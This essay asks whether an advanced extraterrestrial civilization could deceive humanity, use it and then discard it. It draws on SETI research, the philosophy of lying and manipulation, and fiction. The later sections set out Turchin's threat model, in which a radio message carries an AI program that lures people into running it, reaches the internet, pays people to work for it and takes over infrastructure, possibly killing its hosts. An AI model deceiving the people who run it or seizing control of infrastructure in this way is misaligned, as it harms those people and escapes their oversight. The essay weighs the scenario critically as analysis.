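# Could a more advanced civilization deceive humanity, use it and then discard it?

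## The scenario and what it assumes

Contact with an extraterrestrial civilization means any event in which such a civilization affects humanity, from a faint radio signal in a telescope's data to a ship in orbit. Nobody has recorded such an event. Scientists have written about the possibility since the late 1950s, and novelists for longer. Their forecasts range from the end of disease to human extinction. In one forecast, a civilization more advanced than ours contacts us and appears helpful, people do some work for it, and it abandons or destroys them once the work is finished.

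The scenario has four steps: contact, offer, enlistment and discarding. After contact, the sender (the civilization, or a machine or message acting for it) offers something, perhaps knowledge or protection. Humans then do something the sender wants, whether in return for the offer, as a favour or because they are following instructions. Finally, the sender ends the partnership against its helpers' interests by neglecting them, shutting them out, subjugating them or killing them. For example, a signal might carry the design of a reactor and a promise of cheap power, but the finished reactor might also do something else, which its builders notice too late.

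An honest sender could take the same first three steps, so the worst case could look like the best case until the betrayal. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011), a survey of possible outcomes, describes a best case in which a civilization helps to solve problems such as hunger and disease. Its first message might even explain how to avoid a technological catastrophe.

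Given a sender, the story needs four premises:

1. The sender needs human help, or gains enough from it to make asking worthwhile.
2. Once it has what it wanted, breaking faith suits the sender better than keeping it.
3. The sender can hide this from the people it enlists until they can no longer do anything about it.
4. People accept the offer, or enough of them do.

These assumptions call for different kinds of evidence. The first depends on what an old and powerful civilization could lack. Game theory and the history of alliances between unequal peoples bear on the second. The third raises two questions: whether friendly behaviour can ever prove friendly intentions, and whether a stronger mind can deceive a weaker one that is on its guard. Observed cases of deception help a little there, although none involves extraterrestrials. The fourth is about human politics.

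A larger capability gap, meaning the difference between two agents in knowledge, reasoning and power to act, makes some of the four premises more likely and others less likely. A sender far ahead of us could easily conceal its intentions and would lose little by betraying us, but the further ahead it is, the harder it is to see what it would want from us. If it truly depends on human work, humans can bargain with it. It would therefore be a mistake to guess a probability for each premise and multiply them as if they were independent.

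### Signals, probes and visitors

Two human activities could bring about contact. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, consists mostly of listening with radio telescopes. METI, messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending messages to the stars. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, counted about a hundred searches up to that time. They compared the share of possible signals those searches had covered to 1.6 cups of water out of all the world's oceans.

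*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) reviewed searches for radio beacons, waste heat from giant structures around stars, and alien objects in the solar system, and found no definite detections so far. Astronomers have picked up a few candidate radio signals, most famously the "Wow" signal detected by an Ohio telescope, but none of them a second time. Because astronomers have examined so little of the search space, the lack of detections is weak evidence that no senders exist. The International Academy of Astronautics has principles for handling a discovery, which its SETI Committee updated in 2026 (Boyle, 2026, *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*).

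The closest thing to a recent alarm was over 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object astronomers have seen passing through our solar system. In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) speculated that it might be a "possibly hostile" artifact, but they called the paper largely a pedagogical exercise and said a natural object was by far the most likely explanation. Astronomers class it as a comet because it has an icy nucleus and a cloud of gas and dust, according to NASA's *Quick Facts about 3I/ATLAS*. In *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025) reported a radio search that ruled out any continuous transmitter above 0.1 watts, about a tenth of the power of a mobile phone.

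Because no signal travels faster than light, a question sent to a civilization 50 light years away, which is close by the standards of the galaxy, would take 50 years to arrive, and the answer would take another 50 to come back. Baum and colleagues follow the astronomer Carl Sagan in calling such an exchange a project for several generations. The people who accepted an offer would be dead before anyone learned whether the sender had kept its word, and the sender's own leaders might have changed in the meantime. The delay also makes deception harder, because the sender cannot watch its audience and adjust the story, and must compose most of it in advance.

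Researchers disagree about how much such a civilization could know about us. Baum and colleagues suggest that a civilization within 50 light years could be watching our old television broadcasts, and that it would have decades to prepare before we learned that it knew of us. Billingham and Benford conclude that no receiver of credible size could have made out the content of the signals Earth has leaked into space so far. If they are right, a distant sender might know that Earth is inhabited but know almost nothing about what we want to hear.

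All this applies to signal-only contact, in which information arrives but nothing that can act physically. Here the premise that the sender needs humans is the easiest to accept. The sender has no means of acting within light years of Earth, so it depends on people to do whatever it wants done here, even if that is only transmitting the message to other stars. It is harder to see how the sender could discard its helpers, since it can hurt them only through what they themselves build or do. Billingham and Benford therefore see no innate risk in listening apart from culture shock. They regard messages with instructions for assembling dangerous organisms as science fiction, and they point out that nobody is obliged to respond. This is a fair defence of listening, but it does not cover the case in which people decode a set of instructions and want to follow them.

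Sending a probe would be slow but does not seem impossible. Corbet notes that the trip to the nearest star would take about 100,000 years at the speed of NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, while proposed laser-driven sails might do it in decades. Once here, a probe could hold a conversation with delays of minutes or hours. It could study its listeners, change its approach and perhaps act on its own. Its makers would still be far away, so it would have to decide most things for itself, and it might not be kind even if they were. Corbet suggests that civilizations might hold back from building self-copying probes for fear of what the machines could become. Because a probe would arrive with little, it might want local labour or materials.

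If the civilization itself or machines with comparable power came to Earth, they could easily discard humanity, since Baum and colleagues think humanity would almost certainly lose a fight. It is harder to explain why they would enlist people in the first place. Visitors who have crossed interstellar space have already solved harder problems than most of those they could ask people to work on.

### Would the sender be more advanced?

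Almost everyone who writes about contact expects the other civilization to be more advanced than ours. The usual reason is that humans have had radio for only about a century, a tiny fraction of Earth's history, and another civilization is very unlikely to have reached the same point in the same century. A less advanced civilization could not reach us at all. Baum and colleagues add that even a civilization younger than ours would probably have to be more advanced to make contact, because we have not managed it ourselves.

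In 1999 a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria, in Crimea, sent the message Cosmic Call 1 towards stars between 32 and 70 light years away. Billingham and Benford calculated that an identical dish could read the message's slower, more robust version only out to about 3 light years, short of the nearest star. A much larger receiver, on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array, would extend that range to about 19 light years. Any civilization that got a readable message to us would very likely have outdone the Evpatoria transmission.

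*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) turns the argument from timing into a small statistical model. It assumes that the lifetimes of technological civilizations follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives and a few long ones, so that a lifetime L has probability density (1/τ)e^(−L/τ), where τ is the mean. It also assumes that our chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to its lifetime, since a long-lived one is more likely to be around when we look. Among detected civilizations the density becomes (L/τ²)e^(−L/τ), and the mean lifetime doubles to 2τ. The paper compares this to an old forest, where trees more than a thousand years old may be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there but 10 per cent of those standing on a given day.

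We would detect such a civilization at a random point in its life. The chance that it is older than ours is then e^(−a/τ), where a is our age as a technological civilization and τ is the mean lifetime of such civilizations. If the mean lifetime were ten times our age, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Nobody knows the mean lifetime, so Kipping and colleagues average over every value up to a ceiling, taking into account only how long our civilization has lasted so far. The detected civilization is then more likely than not to be older if the ceiling is above roughly 2.7 times our age. Counting from the first radio transmissions in the 1890s, that is about 350 years, so the condition seems easy to meet.

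Kipping and colleagues name the model's main weaknesses. Age does not guarantee better technology, and if civilizations grow quieter quickly enough as they age, the result reverses and we should expect to find young ones. The researchers doubt this, since hiding takes effort and a civilization that has never met another has little reason to bother. The model also fits a planned betrayal poorly, because it treats detection as an accident of timing, while a sender with a plan would choose when to make contact. In that case, the simpler argument that reaching us at all takes more than we can do is probably stronger than the statistical one.

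Corbet raises a different objection, that being older may not help a civilization very much. On this view, physics limits technology, so every long-lived civilization ends up at the same level, ahead of present-day Earth but without any further leap as large as the harnessing of electricity. There would be no faster-than-light travel and no shells of machinery around stars. Corbet points to signs that progress on Earth is already slowing: papers and patents overturn less than they used to, the long growth in computer power has faltered, and energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. A few decades on one planet are weak evidence for a limit on every civilization in the galaxy. The stronger part of the argument is that any limit set by physics would apply to every civilization, whatever its biology or politics.

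A sender limited by a plateau might really need help, but it would have more trouble overpowering those who gave it. It might also not bother to ask, since Corbet expects civilizations on the plateau to find one another rather dull, and a civilization still below it duller. However, the plateau mostly limits energy and engineering, and lying takes little of either. Corbet argues that runaway machine intelligence may never happen, or that it would change the virtual world far more than the physical one. This offers little reassurance, because a deception by radio takes place entirely in the virtual world until somebody starts building something in response.

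### Where deception fits among the possible outcomes

In their survey, Baum and colleagues sort the outcomes of contact by their effect on humanity. Humanity could benefit from simply discovering that someone else exists, which would settle an old philosophical question, from cooperating with a civilization willing to share its knowledge, or from repelling an attack and learning from the captured technology. Contact is neutral if the civilization stays invisible to us, or if we notice it and find it useless or a mild nuisance.

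Harmful outcomes take up the most space in the chart. A selfish civilization might intentionally eat, enslave or attack us. A civilization that values everyone's interests equally might also harm us intentionally, either because it sees humanity as a threat to others or because it could use our resources to produce more of what it values. The unintentional harms are imported diseases and invasive species, runaway machines, a computer virus, and the collapse of a culture that has lost its confidence.

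Baum and colleagues give deception no entry of its own. They mention it once, in a sentence about a malicious broadcaster who might lead humans into "a seemingly benign but ultimately destructive course of action", such as building a dangerous device. Oddly, that sentence appears in the part of the paper on unintentional harm, although malicious harm is intentional. They also imagine extraterrestrials who put humans to work mining raw materials for them, and note that this could turn out well or badly depending on the methods used.

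The gap probably exists because the survey mostly assumes that an encounter follows one general course, for one general reason, to one kind of result. A betrayal starts as a beneficial outcome and ends as a harmful one. Baum and colleagues allow that an encounter could change direction, for instance after a shift of power within the other civilization, but a sender that had planned the change from the start wouldn't need such a shift.

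They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, and they warn that the large number of harmful ones does not make harm likely. By the same reasoning, the lack of an entry for deception doesn't show that it is unlikely.

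## What counts as deceiving, using and discarding

A sender could ruin the humans who help it without making a false statement, and in some versions of the scenario it never means to mislead anyone. Lies, selective truths and broken promises call for different precautions. Humans could at least try to check for false statements, but checking would not expose a sender that told only carefully chosen truths. If the sender made a promise sincerely and later broke it, there would have been no deception to detect when it made the promise.

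### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out and tests the traditional definition, in which to lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false, so a lie that nobody believes does not deceive anyone. Deceiving also does not require a statement. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs his bags as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

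Some details of the definition of lying matter more for contact with another civilization than they do among humans. On the traditional definition, you can lie only to someone you regard as a person able to understand you, so a sender that thought of humans roughly as we think of goldfish could deceive them but not lie to them. Lying also requires addressing the victim. If two criminals know the police have tapped their phone and discuss a meeting that will never happen, they deceive the police without lying to them. A civilization that knew we were listening could do the same by staging a radio exchange between two of its own stations.

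The philosopher Thomas Carson would widen the definition of deceiving to cover people who don't know the truth themselves. Someone who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe, but persuades a friend that it is, has deceived the friend if the bridge is dangerous. A distant sender could easily be in this position. It might know nothing about human biology and still call its reactor harmless to get it built.

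Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. A sender could likewise tell us that no civilization that built a certain reactor ever ran short of power again, which would be true if the reactor had destroyed them all.

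Whether withholding information counts as deception is more disputed. Some philosophers say it is deception to stop a person from learning a truth, or merely to leave a false belief uncorrected. Others reply that this only keeps the person ignorant, which is different from being mistaken, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. For contact, it seems better to distinguish withholding from deceiving, since no message could contain everything a civilization knows. But if people announced that they were building the reactor purely for cheap power, and the sender kept quiet about its other function so that they would carry on, it is hard to see how the sender could defend itself against a charge of deception.

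### Manipulation, and promises that go bad

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, though not all such influence is manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most attempts to define it into three groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, for instance by staying hidden from its target, but nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden. Others treat it as trickery, which can create a misplaced emotion as well as a false belief, but this doesn't cover nagging either. A third group treats it as pressure too weak to count as coercion, which leaves out simple misdirection. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Critics complain that this doesn't explain what the two have in common, but it is good enough for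 sorting senders.

A sender could be honest in every sentence and still manipulate people. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of manipulation also include making people doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. A much more advanced sender would find this almost effortless, and people might be right to doubt themselves. In that case it is unclear whether the sender has tricked them, whatever its reasons for raising the subject.

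A promise can be broken without deception. Suppose that a sender sincerely promises humans medical knowledge if they build a relay station. A century later the station works, but a new government in the sender's home system decides not to send the knowledge. Nobody lied, because those who made the promise believed it, but the humans are as badly off as if they had been deceived. Even the government that made the promise might break it once the station works and it no longer benefits from keeping its word.

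The scenario therefore doesn't always need its third premise, that the sender can hide its intention to break its word. The sender may make the offer sincerely and decide to go back on it only after the humans have finished their part.

### Deception without a deceiver

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. They don't need any idea of what a male believes. The philosopher Brian Skyrms covered such cases in his book *Signals* (2010) by defining deception without mentioning intentions or beliefs. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, quotes his definition in full. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically transmits such misinformation and benefits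 from it at the receiver's expense. Natural selection takes the place of human intention here, since the benefit explains why the misleading signal persists.

Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think the formal version counts too many cases as deception. They illustrate one of Skyrms's own examples with an imaginary animal species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers, and a male must choose where to mate but cannot see which type he has met. In each cell, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

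| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females give the same signal, and aquatic ones give another. A male who receives the shared signal knows that the female is equally likely to be either type. Dry land and water are then each worth 5 to him on average and the beach is worth 8, so he goes to the beach. The female gets 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. When the female is terrestrial, the signal also raises the probability that she is amphibious from a third to a half, so by Skyrms's definition she has deceived him.

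In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) objects that she has only said less than she knows. He suggests measuring the receiver's distance from the truth after a signal as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the receiver should then give to the true state. The male starts about 1.6 bits from the truth and the shared signal brings him to 1 bit, so he ends up better informed. This looks right, and the same distinction separates deceiving people from withholding information from them.

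Godfrey-Smith proposes a different test for deception. A use of a signal is deceptive if it exploits the practice of signalling, which other uses keep going, and would destroy that practice if it became common. For example, if most flashes came from predators, male fireflies would have no reason to answer them.

A self-copying message, which leads those who follow it to transmit it onward, could deceive us even if nobody ever decided to lie. Suppose many messages circulate between the stars and change a little as civilizations copy them. Versions that happen to promise great benefits get more followers and more copies, whether or not the benefits exist. Eventually a false promise could reach Earth with no hidden motive for us to discover, and the civilization that relayed it might have been its previous victim.

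The fit is imperfect. Skyrms's definition requires a benefit to the sender, whereas here the message itself benefits by being copied. But Fallis and Lewis follow Skyrms in counting a benefit to an animal's genes even when the animal itself loses, and a benefit to copies of a message is fairly similar. Godfrey-Smith's test also requires honest signals for the deceptive ones to exploit. There may be no honest interstellar messages, but there are plenty of honest instructions on Earth. People follow technical recipes because most of them work, and that habit would make them more likely to follow one received from space.

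### Being used and being discarded

Kant's best-known rule about using people is to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end and never simply as a means", as Lee quotes it in *Persons as Ends*. The word "simply" matters because everyone uses other people. Students use professors to learn, and diners use waiters to get fed. Kerstein (2019) points out in *Treating persons as means* that this is often permissible. Philosophers have argued since Kant about when using someone becomes wrong.

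One of Kant's examples in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) fits a treacherous sender. A man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. The lender can't agree to this plan, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. This suggests a rough test for contact, namely whether the sender could reveal its whole plan, including the ending, and still get the help. In a fair exchange it could. A plumber, for example, takes a job knowing that it will end and that the customer may never call again.

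The test is better at identifying secret plans than hard bargains. People facing an asteroid might knowingly accept servitude in exchange for rescue, but a sender that exploited their desperation would hardly be treating them as ends. The test also passes a sender that is sincere and treats humans fairly at first, then changes its mind a century later and discards them.

Discarding can take four forms:

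- **Neglect:** the sender stops answering, or stops supplying what its helpers have come to rely on.
- **Exclusion:** the sender remains involved with Earth, but people lose their say in decisions that affect them.
- **Subjection:** the sender makes people obey, by force or by controlling something they can't live without.
- **Killing:** the sender destroys its helpers, or knowingly does something that will.

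This order is based on what the sender does to people, which is a poor guide to how many of them suffer. If billions of people had come to depend on the sender's technology for food, neglect could kill more of them than a war. A sender that fails to deliver the promised medicine has cheated its helpers, but may leave them no worse off than before contact, apart from the wasted work. If both sides agreed at the start that the partnership would end, ending it on those terms does not count as discarding.

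### Hard cases from fiction

In Damon Knight's short story "To Serve Man" (1950), pig-like aliens tell the United Nations that they have come to share their peace and plenty with humanity. They supply cheap power and abundant food, disable every army, and invite people on ten-year exchange visits to their planet. Two human translators work out that the title of a stolen alien book is *How to Serve Man*. One of them then translates the first paragraph and discovers that the book is a cookbook.

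The aliens in "To Serve Man" deceived humans about why they had come and what their visits were for. The book's title, which readers remember as the trick, wasn't part of the deception. The aliens wrote the book in their own language, a translator stole it, and humans misunderstood the title. The peace and plenty did arrive, so much of the deception was closer to paltering, or misleading people with true statements, than to lying.

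The aliens treat people merely as means by eating them, but they don't discard them in the sense used here, because the humans never complete a task and become unnecessary. Knight's later story "Idiot Stick" (1958) fits the scenario better. Aliens who say they come in peace pay people with capsules of bliss to put up an enormous building in New Jersey. One alien gets drunk on aspirin and reveals that the building will house a drill, which will plant a bomb in the Earth's core. The aliens lie about their intentions, withhold the building's purpose, plan to kill people, and use some manipulation to keep the workforce happy.

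The Overlords in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) are much harder to judge. They end war and poverty, but they hide their bodies for fifty years because they look like devils, and they hide their purpose for longer. They have come to watch over humanity until its children change into something that can join the Overmind, the vast collective intelligence the Overlords serve. The children leave, no more are born, and the Earth is destroyed.

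The Overlords hide humanity's fate from the adults, mostly by saying nothing about it. Whether this is deception depends on the disputed question of whether withholding information counts, although people plainly believe they have a future and the Overlords let them believe it. The adults never have a say in the decision, and at the end nobody has any further use for them. Yet the Overlords gain little, and they say humanity would have destroyed itself without them. A reader could see the ending as humanity's extinction or as its next stage.

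In the television series *Pluribus* (2025), astronomers receive a signal that encodes a sequence of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. Researchers make the RNA in a laboratory, and it escapes as a virus that joins almost all of humanity into one contented mind. Thirteen people are immune. Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, doubts that a real alien virus would work on us, because its designers would need to know our particular biology.

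No one in the series seems to have lied to the researchers. In the story so far, the signal comes with no promise, and the researchers follow its recipe anyway. The joined humans then plan to build a giant antenna and send the signal to other planets, so it behaves like a self-copying message. It may or may not have originated with a mind that meant to mislead.

The joined humans themselves seem unable to lie. They admit that they want to absorb the thirteen, but they refuse to tell Carol Sturka, an immune novelist, whether the change can be reversed. They also try to charm her out of looking for a cure. This partly works even though she knows what they are doing, which counts against the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

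More than 886 million people died while the virus spread. What it did to the survivors depends on whether they still exist as separate people. If they do, it has subjugated them, however happy they are, and if not, it has in a sense killed them too. Nobody has discarded the joined humans yet, since the signal still depends on them to build the antenna. After that, a message that had evolved only to be copied would no longer depend on their survival.

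## Why an advanced civilization might need human help

A civilization that can cross interstellar space seems to have little use for human workers. Baum and colleagues take this objection from *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, a 1960s book by the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan. Such a civilization should have solved its food and labour problems long ago through machines, artificial synthesis and conservation, so it probably wouldn't travel here for servants. If its machines can build copies of themselves, it wouldn't need to bring many. If one machine copied itself every year, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a million after 20 years.

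The characters in Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) have a similar argument. Astronomers receive instructions from the direction of the star Vega for building a machine whose purpose nobody knows. Black Gate's *The Dream of the Numinous* (2021), a review of the novel, describes a meeting in Paris at which the Soviet delegate suspects a trap, perhaps a Trojan Horse or a device that would destroy the world. An Indian delegate replies that humans are too far behind the Vegans to threaten them. A Chinese delegate thinks it would be impolite to refuse an invitation, and suggests building the machine somewhere like the Moon if people are so afraid of it. According to Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, the characters also decide that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. They turn out to be right to build the machine, which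 carries five people to meet the aliens and brings them home.

Neither of these reassurances is very strong. If humans are too weak to threaten the Vegans, the Vegans have no reason to attack them out of fear, but could still have a use for them. Only a civilization that can already act on Earth could use the simpler ways of destroying life here. In the novel, humans spend years and trillions of dollars on the machine, which suggests that the Vegans had no easy way to deliver one.

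### A sender with no hands on Earth

The objection about labour is much weaker if contact is only by signal, because the sender's machines are all light years away. Sending some of them here would be slow or take a lot of energy. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, point out that wiping out humanity with a malicious message would take fewer resources than sending a fleet of battleships. The physicist Robert Carrigan compared the energy needed to send information by radio and as matter, such as a small ball of DNA. The amounts are similar if the matter travels at about one hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). At that speed, a package would take 5 million years to cover 50 light years. Because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed,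 going a thousand times faster would take a million times the energy, and the trip would still last 5,000 years.

The sender also can't bypass people by hacking their computers remotely. Carrigan raised this possibility in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), but Leech concludes in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* that a sender with no feedback could not infect computers whose design it doesn't know. Somebody on Earth would have to read the message, understand it and choose to act on it.

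The astrophysicist Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot based a BBC television series, *A for Andromeda* (1961), on this dependence. Scientists pick up a signal from the Andromeda galaxy that describes a computer and a program to run on it. Once built, the computer gives them instructions for making a living being, a young woman they call Andromeda. Without the scientists, the senders would have no computer on Earth and no body to work through. Turchin recounts that Andromeda and the computer develop advanced technology for the military, and that greed for it overcomes people's early suspicions. In Cooper's summary, the computer aims to take over humanity with Andromeda as its tool. The main characters eventually realize that the computer is hostile and destroy it, which kills her.

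Edge's *Interstellar Viruses* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as remarking in 1970 that in one area, presumably software, you can "send the cat itself" instead of a picture of a cat. Unlike a picture, a program running on Earth could carry out its maker's aims without waiting decades for orders.

The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested another motive, reproduction, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In Turchin's summary, people download an intelligent program from space that promises its host new opportunities. Once it has fooled the host, it makes millions of copies of itself, destroys the host and uses the planet's resources to send its offspring to other worlds. Turchin compares it to a digger wasp, whose young feed on prey that the mother has paralysed. Such a program needn't be hostile. It needs a planet's worth of transmitters to spread, and at first only the inhabitants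 can provide them.

In a second paper, published in 2006, Carrigan suggested that a signal might contain bait to make people build a dangerous device. He also thought that people might read the message without recognizing the danger, because it could be so large "that the underlying intent of the message would not be apparent", as quoted by Centauri Dreams. He estimated that a desktop operating system takes up about 1 gigabyte and an education through graduate school 1 to 10 gigabytes. At 100,000 bits a second, the rate Leech takes from Carrigan's work, 10 gigabytes, or about ten thousand long novels in plain text, would arrive in a little over nine days.

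A message's length alone is a fairly weak disguise, because people could study the message for decades before building anything. The disguise would work better if the important part were a program whose behaviour nobody could predict without running it.

### Turchin's scenario

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on threats to human survival, has described how such a plan might work in more detail than earlier writers did. The transmission has five parts: a beacon, a language lesson, some bait, the plans for a simple computer and the code for a program. Only the program is essential, and the other parts are there to get people to notice, understand and run it.

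The beacon could be a star surrounded by artificial structures, visible from thousands or perhaps hundreds of millions of light years away. Near it, a much weaker transmitter would repeat the message in a loop. Turchin suggests a rate of 100 bits a second, so a year-long loop would hold about 0.4 gigabytes.

The language lesson consists of pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a marker at the end of each line. Photographs of electronic parts appear beside their symbols, and the symbols then make up a circuit diagram. Any civilization that can receive the signal should recognize the parts, since it needed them to build its radio. The simplest general-purpose computer takes only a few tens of transistors, and people could simulate it on a computer they already have. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, McConnell (2021) also considers sending algorithms in a message, including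 programs complex enough to produce a form of consciousness when the receivers run them.

Turchin thinks nearly every civilization with radio would understand pictures, because eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. Carrigan was less sure, and imagined a dog-like species for whom scents would matter more than images. The program must also be small enough to send. Turchin relies on Carrigan's estimate that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte. Carrigan put the useful information in the human genome at 0.05 gigabytes, which suggests that the starting instructions for an intelligent being can be short. However, a genome needs a living cell to read it, and the brain it produces needs years of experience. A short program might likewise need a lot of help from its hosts.

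Turchin describes four kinds of bait. The senders might admit that the program is an artificial intelligence but present it as a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems. They might promise power over the other recipients to whoever builds the computer first. They might warn of an enemy civilization and offer us a protective alliance that requires building a certain installation. Or they might offer access to a galactic network, for which we would need a more powerful receiver with computers in it.

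These offers require different amounts of trust. The offer of aid appeals to people who believe the sender is kind. The offer of power could tempt even people who think the sender is wicked, as long as they expect the machine to work and fear that a rival will build it. The warning of a distant enemy makes refusal look dangerous, and nobody on Earth could check whether that enemy exists. The network may be the most plausible offer, because it gives the sender an ordinary motive for writing to strangers and astronomers would probably like to have one anyway. Turchin concedes that any of the four offers could be true.

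A sender could combine bait with a second set of instructions. In the film *Species* (1995), as Cooper recounts it, astronomers receive a method for making limitless fuel together with a blueprint for alien DNA. Scientists use the DNA to make a hybrid, which kills people while trying to breed an invading army. Turchin also suggests that the message could appear to be meant for someone else, so that people think they have intercepted a secret. It might not need bait at all, because if tens of thousands of people had a copy, somebody would probably run the program out of curiosity.

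At first the program needs people for almost everything, including its computer, its electricity and its knowledge of the world. If it reaches the internet, it can earn money, order parts and pay people to follow instructions without knowing what they are working for. Once it controls enough material infrastructure, it no longer needs people. Turchin says it might then kill them to stop them from resisting, or to turn the Earth and everything on it into transmitters for sending the message onward, but he doesn't assume that it would want to.

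An artificial intelligence might depend on people for years after it had outwitted them. If it killed its helpers, it would need robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and somebody would first have to build those robots. Turchin cites a much faster scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an artificial intelligence gains control of its own physical infrastructure within weeks.

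### Would most messages be traps?

Turchin argues that such messages, if possible, could account for a large share of all signals even if their senders are extremely rare, because a civilization captured by the program would put most of its energy into transmitting. Earth spends less than a million dollars on messages to the stars, which Turchin puts at about one hundred-millionth of our resources. He assumes that healthy civilizations spend a similar share, and concludes that a captured one would transmit about ten million times more.

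Suppose there are C captured civilizations and H healthy ones, and each captured one transmits k times as much as a healthy one. If our chance of detecting a civilization's signal is proportional to how much it transmits, the probability that the first signal we detect comes from a captured civilization is kC/(kC + H). With one captured civilization, ten million healthy ones and k equal to ten million, the probability is one half. With ten captured civilizations instead of one, it is about 91 per cent.

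The result depends heavily on k. A civilization that spent everything on transmission would outspend Earth by a factor of a hundred million, so Turchin's value of ten million means spending a tenth of its resources. The assumption that healthy civilizations are as uninterested in sending messages as we are is more doubtful. k depends on their average spending, which a few enthusiasts could raise enormously. If one healthy civilization in ten thousand spent 1 per cent of its resources on messages, the average would be about a hundred times Earth's share. k would then fall to about a hundred thousand, and the probability in Turchin's example would fall from one half to about 1 per cent.

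Such enthusiasts are at least as easy to imagine as captured civilizations. Sagan often described an "Encyclopaedia Galactica" that would hold all of a civilization's knowledge. In James Gunn's novel *The Listeners* (1972), which Cooper discusses, the senders have died out, but their automatic transmitters still broadcast everything they knew.

Turchin's argument also depends on recipients complying. He says that only one civilization has to start the process, and only once, and that it could even start by accident if a harmless research program sent between the stars changed slightly as it was copied. But one start is enough only if the message then spreads. Suppose a captured civilization's broadcasts reach n others that are able to run the program, and each has a probability p of decoding it, running it and losing control. The number of captured civilizations grows only if np is greater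 than 1. If p is one in a thousand, each captured civilization has to reach more than a thousand others that are able to run the program.

Turchin thinks a civilization is vulnerable only between its first radio telescopes and its first powerful artificial intelligence, which could recognize the trap. That period may last only decades, and on Earth it may already be ending. A transmitter that ran for millions of years could catch many civilizations at this stage, but only if new ones kept appearing within its range and few of them became powerful. Turchin thinks the most likely reason few would become powerful is that most die out. Finding such a message would therefore be evidence that young civilizations seldom survive, and a civilization with poor prospects might have less to lose by running the program.

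When recipients comply, the messages should get better at spreading. Turchin imagines civilizations about 100 million light years apart, the first of which appeared 5 billion years ago. That leaves time for about 50 rounds of copying, which would favour the messages that produce the most powerful transmitters and those that make the most tempting promises.

But if such loud transmitters exist, astronomers should probably have noticed one. The lack of detections is weak evidence against ordinary signals, but much stronger evidence against beacons built to be noticed by astronomers who aren't looking for aliens. Turchin acknowledges that selection could fill the sky with strong signals from different sources, and that we see none. A sender might make its signal faint on purpose so that only a civilization with good computers would find it, but it would then give up much of the loudness that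 made captured civilizations easy to meet.

Turchin himself says the necessary combinations of conditions are not very probable and the risk may be minor, but that it deserves attention because the result could be human extinction. The selection argument is a good reason not to assume that the typical message comes from the typical civilization. It doesn't show that most messages are traps, because nobody knows any of the numbers it depends on.

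### What people could offer a visitor

A sender whose machines are already in the solar system can use them for work there, so the objection that it wouldn't need human labour applies again. Economics offers a partial answer. Suppose one of the sender's machines can either mine a tonne of ore or survey a square kilometre of seabed in an hour, while a human crew needs 10 hours for the ore and 1,000 for the survey. The machine is better at both jobs, but every hour it spends mining is an hour it can't spend surveying. The sender therefore gains by leaving the mining to humans and giving them something in return.

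The visitor has a reason to hire people only while machines are scarce and building another would take more resources than dealing with people. A small probe that has just arrived might be short of machines for years, but a large fleet probably never would be.

An advanced civilization might need humans for their local knowledge. Even after listening to our broadcasts for decades, it might not know which officials really make decisions or what would start a panic. Human advisers could explain, but the civilization could record everything they told it, so it would need them less with every answer.

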